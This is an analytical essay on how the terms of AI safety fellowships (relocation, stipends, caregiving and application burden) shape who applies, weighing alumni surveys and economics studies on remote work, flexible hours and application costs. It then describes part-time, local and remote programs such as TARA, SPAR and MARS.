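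Moves can fail for similar reasons after a program begins. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, written by a Generator resident, lists a move that does not work for a partner among the ordinary reasons people leave AI safety roles. The resident planned to mentor a project in autumn 2026 that would interview people in the field about their families and friends and, where possible, interview those families and friends too. The interviews could provide information that programs rarely collect, but they would still start with people who had managed to enter the field.

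Survey data on carers are even scarcer. None of the 15 barriers in the survey from Australia and New Zealand concerned children or other dependants. MATS's published survey of its alumni reported respondents' degrees but not whether they had dependants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* mentions people who cannot attend because of location, visa, funding or timing, but leaves them out of its framework for advising rejected applicants. Research on carers is also limited in science more widely. The US National Academies commissioned McKay, Sheppard and Lowe's small interview study, *Supporting Caregivers Working in STEM*, because of "critical gaps in evidence".

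This silence may mean that carers rarely attend because the terms exclude them, or that they attend without writing about it. Most fellows are also young, so few would have children even if every program offered childcare. Wise thinks women still do more of the parenting in most couples within effective altruism. If that also holds among potential fellows, long absences would deter more women than men and could explain some of the gender gap among applicants. Nobody has collected the data needed to check.

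A residential program in Berkeley can offer families more support than AI safety programs advertise. SLMath, a mathematics institute there, employs a consultant who helps visiting mathematicians find schools and childcare, according to its *Child Care*. The institute also gives special consideration to invited members' partners who apply to a separate research program. This policy helps couples in which both partners are mathematicians, while the consultant could help any parent who can afford local childcare.

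### The MATS alumni survey

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, 82% said the same of their peers, and 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS.

One respondent wrote that the community had helped them refine their ideas in ways that would have been impossible "if I weren't in Berkeley". Another rated the experience slightly negative because it had made them feel they did not belong in the AI safety community. Of the respondents, 15% had made none of the kinds of connections MATS asked about. The high ratings for peers suggest that a cohort is valuable, but respondents were not comparing an in-person cohort with a remote one.

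The survey also found that 30% of the alumni who responded would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The program may have been able to pay less and fund more places, although most respondents would have wanted at least some pay. Fewer than half of alumni answered, so the share of all alumni willing to attend unpaid could range from about 14%, if none of the others would have done so, to 68%, if all of them would have.

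A larger problem is survivorship bias. MATS asked only attendees about pay, so the answers leave out people who stayed away because they could not live on the stipend.

A survey of a program's alumni can overstate how many capable people would attend unpaid. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people could do the research. Forty of them have enough savings to attend on any stipend, and 18 of those 40 would come unpaid. Of the 60 without savings, the current stipend allows 20 to attend. The program then has 60 alumni, of whom 18, or 30%, would have come unpaid, compared with 18% of all 100 capable people. If the program cuts the stipend and the 20 people without savings stop coming, the share among its alumni rises to 45%. The cut would appear justified because the people it harmed would no longer be in the survey.

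Before this survey, MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for its winter 2023–24 program, citing alumni feedback. The cut may have been sensible if it paid for more places, but alumni could not say whom it would deter. The stipend for winter 2027 works out at $40 an hour again, although inflation has reduced its value.

Attending a program does not remove a person's other constraints. One respondent had spent years applying for "any AI safety positions that work with my constraints" and had found short-term grants too stressful. Such a person counts as a success in the program's admission records but may still be unable to stay in the field.

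### How far volunteers' accounts can be trusted

Testimony from volunteers is good evidence that a problem exists. One credible account of a multi-day in-person test shows that some employers use such tests, and the interviewees who left secure jobs while supporting families show that at least some experienced people who struggle to enter the field are committed. Volunteers can also point out causes that program staff would not think to ask about, such as two deadlines on the same weekend.

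Seven of the 18 professionals (39%) found it unsustainable to continue, but this is not a reliable estimate of how common the problem is. Most of the 18 had responded to an article about difficulties in entering the field. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

The interviews can also understate the barriers. One interviewee withheld criticism of an organisation because it was also a reference and had close contacts with other potential employers. People who are still applying have good reason to do the same. The interviewers also spoke only to professionals who had made a substantial effort to enter AI safety, so they would have missed someone who gave up after reading that a fellowship required three months in Berkeley.

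Researchers could get a better sample by picking people at random from the enrolment list of an introductory online course, including those who never applied to a program. They could ask everyone the same questions about work, money and family before the next application round and then see who applied, instead of asking people to explain their decisions afterwards.

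## What studies in other fields show

No AI safety program appears to have published a controlled experiment on how its terms affect who applies. Economists have run such experiments on job adverts, university aid and welfare benefits, usually changing one term for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else. Others have studied what happened when employers closed their offices or advertised jobs as remote.

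Programs have a fixed number of places, so the quality of the applicants a barrier deters matters more to them than how many it deters. A long form saves applicants and reviewers time if it deters only people reviewers would have rejected, but it weakens the cohort if it deters people who would have got in.

### Application costs and who they deter

Staff at local US Social Security Administration offices help people file claims for disability benefits, though they don't decide who is medically eligible. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the effects of 118 office closures. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in areas that lost their nearest office with the change over the same period in areas that lost theirs several years later. This removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

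Applications fell by 10% after a closure, and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. In the average postal area, that meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every three months. If the closures did not change the outcome for people who still applied, almost 80% of those deterred by the extra difficulty would have qualified for benefits by the government's own standard, compared with only about half of all applicants normally.

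The effect was largest among people with little education, low earnings or moderately severe conditions. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at neighbouring offices, only 4% to driving distance and the rest to other burdens of switching offices. The average wait for walk-in visitors rose by less than five minutes, and processing took only about three days longer.

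Most applicants to AI safety fellowships are well educated and can fill in a form without a caseworker. The closest equivalent to the help a local office provides is advice from a former fellow, who can explain what reviewers want and read a draft. People far from the AI safety hubs are less likely to know a former fellow.

The finding also depends on how strictly one defines who deserves benefits. When Deshpande and Li assumed that only the most severely disabled people did, the closures did more good than harm, probably because they mainly deterred people with moderate disabilities. A fellowship that admits 4% of its applicants also has a very strict standard, so a long form may do it little harm if the form mostly deters people who are good but not outstanding.

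Two experiments that Deshpande and Li describe had the opposite result. In Indonesia, Alatas and colleagues compared automatic enrolment in a welfare program with requiring households to apply in person, and the requirement mainly screened out better-off households. In the United States, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo helped people apply for food assistance. The average recipient was then healthier and received a smaller benefit, which suggests that the help brought in people with less need. Both results fit Nichols and Zeckhauser's theory that a burdensome application can direct aid to those who need it most.

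Hiring is a closer comparison, because employers look for skill rather than need. Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021), in *The Selection of Talent*, ran an experiment in Addis Ababa with an employer advertising clerical jobs. When people phoned to ask about a job, a third heard that they would receive 100 birr (about $4.50) for completing the application tests. Another third heard that the job paid twice the usual wage, and the rest heard the usual terms.

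J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia* describes an experiment with 4,689 people who called about a job. In the comparison group, 41% applied. Paying people to apply raised this share by 11.5 percentage points, and doubling the wage raised it by 18.7 points, but even for a single month of employment, the higher wage cost the employer 16 times as much as the payment. The payment also attracted applicants with higher average scores on a cognitive test and slightly better grades. Women, unemployed people and those with less experience accounted for most of this improvement. When local managers guessed the paid applicants' test scores, 66% guessed too low.

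Abebe and colleagues found that applying was more costly for more capable jobseekers. They attribute this to "dynamic selection", in which capable people who can easily afford to apply soon find work and stop looking. Many of the capable people still searching are therefore those for whom each application is expensive.

Something similar could happen in AI safety. A talented student with free evenings may get into a fellowship on the second attempt before an equally talented parent has found time to apply once. But active jobseekers in Addis Ababa spent about a quarter of their weekly budget on looking for work, so a small payment removed a real obstacle. Fellowship applicants mainly need time, which a payment cannot easily replace. The payment in Addis Ababa also left applicants' average work experience unchanged, so the experiment is weak evidence about mid-career people.

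Even a very small effort can deter people from applying. In *Why Don't Jobseekers Search More?*, Vyborny, Garlick and colleagues (2024) report that applications on a job platform in Pakistan rose by 600% when the platform phoned jobseekers to start the application, so that they no longer had to notice a text message and make time to respond. According to IGC's *How phone calls can encourage people to apply for jobs in Pakistan*, 5.9% of the extra applications led to an interview, compared with 6.3% of those in the control group. The difficulty of getting started had therefore screened out people who were about as employable as those who applied without a call. A phone call would probably increase fellowship applications much less, because applicants would still have to spend hours writing.

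These five studies disagree about whom a cost deters, and the likely reasons differ too:

| Setting | What changed | People gained or lost | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US disability benefits | Help with claims became harder to get | Lost people who were more likely than average to qualify | Paperwork is hardest for people with little education |
| Indonesian welfare | Households had to apply in person | Lost mainly better-off households | The benefit was worth less to them than the time |
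| US food assistance | People received help with the application | Gained people with less need | Many of those in greatest need had already applied |
| Clerical jobs in Ethiopia | Applicants received $4.50 | Gained abler people | Capable people with low costs had already found work |
| Job platform in Pakistan | Starting an application became easier | Gained people of similar quality | The effort of starting had little to do with skill |

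An obstacle screens people well when those who give up don't much want or need what is on offer, but badly when they give up because they lack help, money or time. Fellowship applicants probably give up for both reasons. An engineer with a passing interest in AI safety and a committed engineer with a newborn may stop at the same application question, and nobody has measured how many there are of each. The Ethiopian result comes from the setting most like a fellowship's search for talent, and it suggests that programs should not assume that most people who give up have little interest.

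### Guarantees and conditional promises

Uncertainty about an offer's terms can deter people as much as the terms themselves. High-achieving students from poor families often don't apply to selective American universities, even when generous aid would make them cheaper than the alternatives. In *Closing the Gap*, Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy with the University of Michigan. They randomly assigned about 500 high schools to two groups. In one group, high-achieving students from low-income families received a letter promising four years of free tuition if the university admitted them, with no financial forms to complete. Similar students in the other group received the university's usual recruitment material.

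The promise cost the university very little, because nearly all of these students would have qualified for free tuition anyway. Even so, 68% of the students who received it applied, compared with 26% of those who did not. The share who enrolled at a highly selective university rose from 12% to 27%.

*The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial that compared a guarantee with a conditional promise. The researchers randomly assigned 477 schools, with 1,796 students, to three groups. One group received the guarantee. The second received an equally attractive letter about an existing free-tuition scheme, for which the university would check each family's finances after admitting the student. The third received ordinary material.

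| Letter | Applied | Effect on enrolment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary material | 35% | – |
| Free tuition after a later check of finances | About 43% | None detected |
| Guaranteed free tuition | 63% | Rose from 17% to 26% |

Students in all three groups were poor enough to expect about the same aid, but the groups differed in whether students could be sure of it before they applied.

The extra applicants were no weaker than the others, so many capable people had been ruling themselves out. *Degrees of Mobility* (Burland, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the first trial, reports that the university admitted applicants from both groups of schools at similar rates. It accepted 46% of applicants who met the trial's criteria, compared with 29% of all applicants. Students who had received the guarantee were also 12 percentage points more likely to earn a degree from a highly selective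 university.

The guarantee came early, lasted four years and required no forms, so the trials cannot show which of these features mattered most. Dynarski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bettinger and colleagues that suggests the forms matter. Professional help with aid applications raised the share of people who completed two years of college by 8 percentage points, from 40%, while detailed information about aid had no effect.

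Unlike teenagers deciding on a four-year degree, adults deciding on a three-month fellowship can usually read a contract and estimate their own costs. But most flexible terms in AI safety programs resemble the conditional letter, because applicants often learn only late in selection whether they qualify. The Michigan results suggest that a firm promise to people in defined circumstances would attract more of them than the same flexibility granted case by case. Such a promise would be harder for a program to make than it was for the university, which knew in advance that most of the students would qualify. A remote place may depend on a mentor who has not yet read the application.

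### Remote and flexible jobs

The best evidence on location requirements comes from American technology start-ups, which recruit many of the same engineers as AI safety programs. Hsu and Tambe (*Remote Work and Job Applicant Diversity*, 2024) used data from AngelList Talent, a job platform that required employers to state whether each job was remote. They matched remote listings from 2018 to 2022 with office-based listings for similar roles, with similar pay, posted at about the same time.

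In a matched sample of roughly 56,000 listings, remote jobs attracted about 15% more applications from women and 33% more from members of underrepresented racial minorities than office-based jobs did. Applicants for remote jobs also had 17% more experience in the role, or about 11 months more than the average of about five and a half years among applicants for office-based jobs.

Employers chose which jobs to make remote, and those jobs may have been attractive for other reasons, so Hsu and Tambe also looked at jobs that would probably have been office-based if the pandemic had not closed offices. Among these, remote listings attracted 10% more women, 21% more minority applicants, and applicants with 18% more experience. The similar results make the finding more credible, although the pandemic also changed what people wanted from a job.

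The figures for women are the least certain. In the raw data, women made up a slightly larger share of applicants for office-based jobs than for remote ones, and the difference reversed only after Hsu and Tambe adjusted for the kind of job. About 30% of applications did not include the applicant's gender, and 58% did not include race. Hsu and Tambe got similar results when they inferred gender and race from applicants' names.

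Remote listings increased applications from minorities most in cities where minorities made up a small share of local applicants. Berkeley was in the lowest fifth of cities by that share. Many of the additional applicants lived in places such as Miami and Atlanta, which suggests that distance from the jobs was one reason so few had applied before.

These results carry over fairly well to who would apply to a remote fellowship. They are less informative about mid-career people, because a pool that averages six years of experience instead of five may still contain few people with fifteen. They also concern permanent jobs rather than short fellowships. Some people who would never move to Berkeley permanently might go for 12 weeks, and others who would move their family for a permanent job might not do so for a fellowship.

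People who applied for remote jobs accepted advertised salaries about 7% lower on average. When Hsu and Tambe compared different applications by the same person, the gap was only about 4%. Most people therefore seem to place a modest value on remote work. But an average doesn't show which people cannot move at all. A carer with no one to take over, for example, would not accept an office job at any realistic salary.

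The platform had no records of who received an offer, so the study cannot show whether the additional applicants were good enough to hire. Hsu and Tambe cite two studies that give some reason to doubt that they were. In a data-entry experiment in India, Atkin and colleagues found that the most capable workers tended to choose the office. Emanuel and Harrington found that productive workers at a call centre avoided remote jobs, where they were less likely to be promoted and would be grouped with less productive colleagues.

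Talented people might avoid a remote fellowship for the same reason, particularly if mentors and employers regarded it as second best. The risk is greater for a separate remote program than for a remote option within an existing one, where everyone passes the same selection process and lists the same program on their CV. Research programs test applicants more thoroughly than call centres do, so a weaker applicant pool would not necessarily lead to a weaker cohort.

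#### Flexible hours

Most experiments with flexible hours have worked by changing job adverts. In *Gender Differences in Preferences for Flexible Work Hours*, Banerjee, Bharati and colleagues (2024) posted 320 adverts for 80 two-hour tasks, such as proofreading and coding, on an international freelancing site. Half of the adverts fixed the time, and the others let the freelancer choose any two-hour window that day. The flexible adverts attracted 24% more women and 12% more men, with no loss of quality.

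The experiment's two-hour freelance task closely resembles a timed selection test, though it is very different from a fellowship. The results suggest that a fixed time slot for a test or interview will deter some capable people, more of them women than men, and that letting applicants choose the hour has little downside. They don't show whether a research project would work at 20 hours a week.

In *How to Attract Talent?*, Fuchs, Heinz and colleagues (2025) worked with a large semiconductor company that was hiring engineers and other technical staff at a rural site in Germany. For a year, the company posted three versions of each job advert in random order. The job was the same in all three, but one emphasised flexibility, another emphasised career advancement and the third emphasised neither.

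For entry-level jobs, the flexibility advert raised applications by 44% and the career advert raised them by 35%. Neither had much effect on applications for jobs that required experience. The career advert attracted more men and more well-qualified people, who received more invitations to interviews. The flexibility advert attracted both women and men, with little sign that applicants were better qualified, though their quality did not fall.

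This seems to conflict with Hsu and Tambe's finding that remote listings attract more experienced people. The results may differ because the start-ups offered different terms, while the German company only described its existing terms differently. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that experienced applicants learn less from an advert because they already know what employers in their industry are like. A mid-career applicant to AI safety has worked for years but knows little about the field's programs, and so may respond to an advert more as a newcomer would. Clearer wording could therefore help, but it is no substitute for changing the terms when an applicant needs different ones.

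In a related survey of 2,000 science and engineering students, those who read the career advert also expected the job to be less flexible, even though the advert did not say this. A fellowship advertised as an intense route into the field may likewise lead carers to expect less flexibility.

Part-time work is closer to what many carers need. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, ran a trial in which one group of managers advertised jobs as open to part-time workers by default. Applications per vacancy rose by 50%, and the share from women rose from 38% to 51%, which implies that applications from women doubled and those from men rose by about a fifth. The trial covered few vacancies, so the size of the effect is uncertain. No manager in the group opted out, which suggests that some posts had been full-time out of habit rather than necessity.

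The same organisation reports that job adverts offering flexible work on the site Indeed attracted up to 30% more applicants. According to *Encouraging employers to advertise jobs as flexible*, the trials on Indeed covered more than 780,000 adverts and randomised a prompt that encouraged employers to mention flexible work, rather than the flexible terms. Employers who responded to the prompt may have been more attractive in other ways, so the flexible terms may not explain all of the increase.

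#### What prospective students prefer

Most prospective students still want to study full time and in person. GMAC, which runs a widely used business school entrance exam, surveyed 4,253 of them in 145 countries during 2025. Ethier (2026), in *5 Biggest Surprises In GMAC’s New Prospective Student Data*, reports that 79% of men and 67% of women preferred that format. The 12-percentage-point gap was the widest since at least 2019.

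GMAC suggests caregiving and other family duties as reasons, so some women may have chosen the format they could manage rather than the one they liked best. But women's preference for in-person study rose between 2023 and 2024 before dipping, and family duties are unlikely to have changed that quickly. The survey also reached only people already considering business school, so it missed anyone who had ruled it out because of the format.

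Business schools and fellowships both offer contacts as well as teaching, so their applicants may have similar reasons for wanting to attend in person. If so, a switch to remote study would disappoint most applicants, including most women. The figures support adding a remote format more than replacing the in-person one. Running both would be harder for a fellowship than for a university, because a fellowship has dozens of participants rather than hundreds.

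### What people lose by working apart

Studies that measure only how much people produce often find that remote work raises output. Hsu and Tambe describe a 13% rise in productivity among staff at a Chinese call centre who worked from home, and a 4.4% rise among American patent examiners who could work from anywhere. Both groups did well-defined tasks they already knew how to do, whereas fellows are learning to do something new, usually with frequent advice.

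Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied that kind of learning among software engineers at a large American online retailer. Colleagues must review and comment on an engineer's code before it is added to the live website, so there is a written record of feedback. Some teams sat together in one building, others were split between two buildings about ten minutes' walk apart, and some had members in other cities.

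Emanuel and colleagues studied 1,055 engineers and about 174,000 comments on code. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat together received 23.9% more comments on each piece of code than engineers whose teams were split between two buildings. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone worked apart. Emanuel and colleagues compared the changes in the two groups and estimate that sitting together had raised feedback by 18.3%. The lost comments were disproportionately the useful ones.

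Young engineers and new employees gained most. Sitting together also seemed to improve engineers' work. After the company asked people to return to the office three days a week, engineers whose teams were together became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on dispersed teams to introduce a serious bug. This is a large improvement, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of changes, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for the effect on feedback. Engineers who had spent longer on teams that sat together continued to write better code after everyone went remote.

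Experienced engineers gave most of the feedback, and they wrote less code of their own when they sat near their teammates.

The engineers resembled typical fellows in some respects. Their average age before the closures was 29, they had been at the company for 1.4 years on average, and most had no children. A fellowship exists to train people, so it should value feedback even more than an employer does. It also wants its participants to find jobs elsewhere, whereas the retailer lost some of its investment when well-trained engineers left for better jobs.

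The comparison is weaker in other respects. The engineers worked on shared code with colleagues who had to review it, while fellows often work on separate projects and may have a mentor in another city. A fellow in London whose mentor works in California benefits from sitting near other fellows but is far from the person who knows most about the project. MATS alumni rated their peers highly, but a peer who is also new to the field may have less to teach than a senior engineer.

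Some findings support the programs' reluctance to make exceptions. When a new remote member joined a team that had sat together, feedback between the original members fell sharply, even though they still shared an office. Emanuel and colleagues think this happened because teams moved their meetings online so that everyone could join. One remote fellow could therefore reduce the feedback that the rest of the cohort give each other. A program might avoid much of this loss by keeping group meetings in person and giving remote fellows separate calls, though the study did not test this.

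Other findings weaken the case for full-time attendance. Under the three-day rule, engineers came in an average of 1.9 days a week, mostly between Tuesday and Thursday, and code quality still improved. If learning in a fellowship works similarly, two well-chosen days a week might preserve much of the benefit. That would help only people who live within commuting distance.

The results are hard to apply to mid-career fellows. Older engineers and those with longer service gained less from sitting together, and when the offices closed, the company began to hire older workers, who needed less training. But an experienced engineer moving into AI safety is new to the field, and the study has no estimate for older newcomers. Someone who already writes good code may lose little by working remotely on an engineering-heavy project, but much more on one that depends on judging which research questions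 are worth asking.

After adjusting their figures, Hsu and Tambe found that remote listings attracted more women. But Emanuel and colleagues found that female engineers lost more feedback than male engineers when they worked apart from their teammates, partly because the women asked fewer colleagues for it. A remote program might therefore admit more women but teach each of them less, unless it scheduled regular feedback so that nobody had to ask for it.

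Research may also suffer when teams are apart. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patent applications from the past half-century. Teams whose members worked in different places were less likely to produce breakthroughs, judged by how later work cited them. Distant colleagues tended to share technical tasks and were less likely to develop ideas or design the research together. The study is observational, so teams that were apart may have differed in other ways. Few fellows produce a breakthrough in three months, so the finding about how teams divide tasks is more relevant to them. A fellow who joins a project that a mentor has already designed probably loses less by being remote than one who has to find a research question.

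Summer research programs for undergraduates, many of which went remote in 2020, are the closest comparison to a fellowship. Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Virtually the Same?*, surveyed students in remote life science programs before and after they took part. The students' confidence in their ability to do research grew about as much as it had in earlier studies of in-person programs. Their sense of being a scientist and their plans for a research career strengthened only if these had been weak at the start. The results were self-reported, and the study had no in-person group from the same period for comparison. Applicants to AI safety fellowships usually begin with a strong interest in the field, so they may be most like the students whose commitment grew least.

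## Part-time, local and remote programs

Several AI safety programs let people take part without quitting their job or relocating. Most are part-time and unpaid, so participants have to find time for them around their other commitments.

### Saturdays in the participant's own city

TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is a 14-week course for people who can't put a career or degree on hold or leave their families for months. It first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, using the curriculum of ARENA, a London bootcamp, with its permission.

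Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 a.m. to 5:00 p.m. After an hour-long lecture, they worked through programming exercises in pairs, with a new partner each week, while a teaching assistant supported both cities remotely. The first three weeks covered the basics of neural networks. The next five covered transformers, the design behind most language models, and mechanistic interpretability. The three after that covered evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In the last three weeks, participants worked on a project of their own.

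Each Saturday covered about one day of the ARENA bootcamp, so the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks. TARA left out reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), which several participants later said they had wanted. Before the project phase, participants also studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions, for a total of about 11 hours a week, including breaks.

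TARA chose 21 of its 46 applicants based on their written applications, without interviews. The odds were far better than at a London fellowship, and applying took less work. Both could change, because the organisers want more applicants and have considered adding interviews and coding tests.

Each participant paid a refundable bond of A$150. Anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and finished a project got back A$165, while anyone who dropped out lost the bond. This gave people a reason to continue after a bad week, and a parent could miss four Saturdays to care for a sick child without losing the money. The bond might deter someone with very little money, but it is a much smaller obstacle than five weeks without pay.

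At TARA, a part-time course, 19 of the 21 participants finished, which is some evidence against the common worry that people with jobs won't complete such courses. Because the group was so small, the completion rate across many similar groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 97%. Every participant paid a bond, which may have helped, but its effect is unknown because there was no group without one to compare.

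The weekly meetings probably helped too. On average, participants estimated their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8%. If they were right, about eight of the 19 would have finished without TARA. The comparison is rough, because people are poor judges of their own persistence and TARA covered less than half of the material.

Participants gave the course an average of 9.43 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Their main complaints were about working in pairs, where a large skill gap sometimes held people back. Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to work in AI safety than before, and one was less motivated because the material was so hard.

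#### What the course cost

The first round cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant (roughly US$600). Most of this was fixed, so each additional participant would have added only A$382 until the group became too large for one teaching assistant.

These figures leave out much of the labour, because the organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants. TARA also used free venues. In a reply to a reader, an organiser acknowledged the cost would otherwise have been much higher, but still thought the model was 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship. That comparison is too favourable to TARA, and ARENA would be a fairer benchmark, because a fellowship pays people to do research and TARA is mainly a course.

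TARA's later pay rates give some idea of the cost of teaching. For its second round in 2026, TARA advertised for teachers at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or about A$14,560 per teacher over 14 weeks. In the first round that year, each teaching assistant was to support about 26 people. At the same ratio, teaching would cost about A$560 per participant, before any pay for organisers.

#### What graduates did next

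By the time TARA published its report on the 2025 course, one participant had accepted a place on a research program and three had part-time AI safety roles based on their projects. TARA found that after six months, 29% had won places on other competitive fellowships, such as SPAR and LASR Labs, and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. Within a year, nine of the 15 graduates it tracked (60%) had secured a fellowship or a role.

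Four of the 19 graduates are missing from that last figure. The share would be 47% if none of them found a place and 68% if all four did. The count could also give a few unpaid hours a week at SPAR the same weight as a full-time research job. One graduate became TARA's technical program manager.

A larger problem is that TARA had no comparison group. The organisers chose people with strong programming skills who already wanted to work on AI safety, and some would have entered the field without the program. The organisers could follow up the 25 applicants they turned down, but those people were probably weaker on average. A better test would be to fill the last few places by lottery among applicants of similar quality, then compare those who got a place with those who didn't a year later. With about ten people in each group, it would take several rounds to detect a difference.

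Some graduates may also have had to relocate. An Australian who went on to LASR Labs in London, for example, faced the move that TARA had let them avoid. TARA doesn't report how many of the nine moved. Its organisers intend it partly as preparation for residential programs, not as a replacement for them. This helps an engineer who wants to test their interest before giving up a salary, but a carer who can never move gains less unless the course leads to remote work or one of the few well-paid local jobs. The organisers also concluded that they had given graduates too little help with next steps.

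#### Expansion across Asia and the Pacific

TARA's first 2026 round targeted seven cities: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Singapore, Manila, Taipei and Tokyo. TARA's founder reported in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* that the program had accepted about 75 people in six cities and had nine places left. For the second round, TARA added Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad and Auckland to its list of possible locations, with the final choice depending on the number and quality of applicants in each city.

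Results may get worse as the program grows. A reader of the 2025 report pointed out that the first round of a course usually draws on pent-up demand, so later rounds in the same place could attract weaker applicants. The reader was less concerned about this for TARA, because few people would travel abroad for a part-time course and each new city has its own pent-up demand.

TARA participants must still live in one of the chosen cities and attend in person, which rules out someone in Perth or a small Indian town. The imagined engineer in Bangalore with 20 hours a week for research would have enough time for the course if it ran there, but she would need someone to look after her parent on Saturdays. People who work weekend shifts or observe the Jewish Sabbath would have trouble with the timetable too.

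TARA reported that 45% of its 2025 participants were full-time professionals, more than a typical fellowship aimed at students might attract. It has not reported how many had ten years of experience or were caregivers, so it is unclear whether the format reached the people most likely to be shut out of other programs.

### Research from home

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote, and its projects last three months. Participants can choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week. They can be undergraduates or mid-career professionals, and many have no research experience. For spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute.

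Programs that don't require moving can still be hard to get into. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, reported 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people, which suggests an acceptance rate of around one in ten. An earlier Kairos job advert, *Head of SPAR*, described rounds with more than 400 mentees and more than 2,000 applicants, which suggests a rate closer to one in five or six. Many of the additional applications seemed weaker, so the odds for a strong applicant may have fallen by less.

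The odds also vary by project. In autumn 2025, SPAR's most popular project received 249 applications and its least popular received five. An applicant with time for only one or two applications can partly compensate by choosing a less famous mentor.

SPAR does not normally pay its mentees. Kairos listed mentee stipends in its advert as one of several ideas for a more ambitious program. SPAR awarded $7,000 in prizes at its Demo Day one year, but only a few people receive prizes, so applicants can't count on one when deciding whether they can afford to take part.

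Kairos has identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programs. It used an AI agent to search for former participants and then checked each case by hand. The total covers SPAR, support for university groups and its other programs, and Kairos considers it conservative. Kairos had trained more than 1,000 people, so the share is below 8%. MATS reports 80%, but it admits people who are already closer to a research job, while many people in Kairos's programs are still students. Kairos also used a strict definition of a relevant employer.

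AI Safety Camp began as an in-person program and now runs online. In the virtual edition from January to April 2026, participants formed teams around projects that other people had proposed. According to AI Safety Camp, each project lead chooses the team and guides its work. Members of all 27 teams had to commit 10 hours a week and join a weekly meeting. But applicants needed only one form to apply to every project.

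*AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*, an online event listing from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, reports that the camp's alumni have founded 10 organisations and secured 43 jobs in AI safety. These totals are hard to interpret without the number of alumni, and earlier in-person camps may have produced some of them. MATS reports that one person who had spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team changed careers in 2025 after taking part in AI Safety Camp and introductory courses, and then joined its staff.

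Small programs may be unable to guarantee pay. Before its 2023 edition, AI Safety Camp could not promise stipends because a confirmed grant had fallen through. If another funder stepped in, participants could receive at least $500 a month, and up to $2,000 for full-time work. People who needed the money had to decide whether to apply before knowing if they would be paid.

Few remote programs are aimed mainly at mid-career people. One exception is the AI Governance Taskforce, run by the British organisation Arcadia Impact. *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort* (Smith, 2026) invited senior and mid-career professionals to work part-time for 12 weeks in small research teams. Participants apply their existing expertise to AI policy, so a lawyer or civil servant would not have to start as a beginner. The same design would be harder to use for technical research, where most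 career-changers first need new skills.

### One week in person

Participants in MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers) meet in person at the start and do the rest from home. For the 2026 summer round, Cambridge AI Safety Hub (2026) planned a "sprint week" in England in July, followed by remote work on the same project. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* (2026) lists two to four weeks of preparation, the week in person, and then eight to ten weeks at 8 to 15 or more hours a week. Each team gets a research manager and at least $2,000 for computing.

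An employee could attend the sprint week by taking five days of annual leave. A parent would need a week of childcare instead of three months. MARS covers flights, accommodation, meals and visa costs, but it does not pay participants. Mentors in the 2025 round received $30 an hour.

Cambridge AI Safety Hub considers MARS similar to SPAR in format and applicants, with MARS's in-person week as the main difference. The Hub reports that mentors and participants generally thought the week gave projects momentum. That is plausible, since a team can agree on a research question and divide up the work much faster in one room. But participants' opinions can't show whether the projects ended up better than SPAR's, and mentors did not have to attend the week.

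The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank that studies legal questions about AI, runs a full-time EU law fellowship from February to April 2027, normally in Cambridge. LawAI will consider remote work for people with compelling reasons, such as family commitments, but everyone must come to Cambridge for a "convening week" of workshops and networking from 8 to 12 February.

Remote fellows receive the same £1,000 a week as other fellows, and LawAI pays for their travel, accommodation and meals during the convening week. A parent who got this exception would be away for about five days rather than ten weeks. LawAI also sponsors visas and will try to arrange remote work if the government refuses one. An applicant in Lagos might therefore be able to take part without a British work visa, although they might still need permission to enter the UK for the convening week.

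The exception is discretionary, but a carer can tell from the terms that their circumstances count. The first application form takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so asking is quick. Taking part is harder for someone who needs to keep a job, because fellows must work full time for at least eight consecutive weeks. LawAI may also adjust the schedule case by case for people with professional commitments.

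### Paid remote fellowships

OpenAI's pilot fellowship lets fellows choose between working remotely and using a desk at Constellation's building in Berkeley (OpenAI, 2026). The program began on 14 September 2026 and ends on 5 February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, a computing budget and a mentor from OpenAI, and must produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper or dataset. The first fellows have not finished, so there are no results to compare with those of in-person programs.

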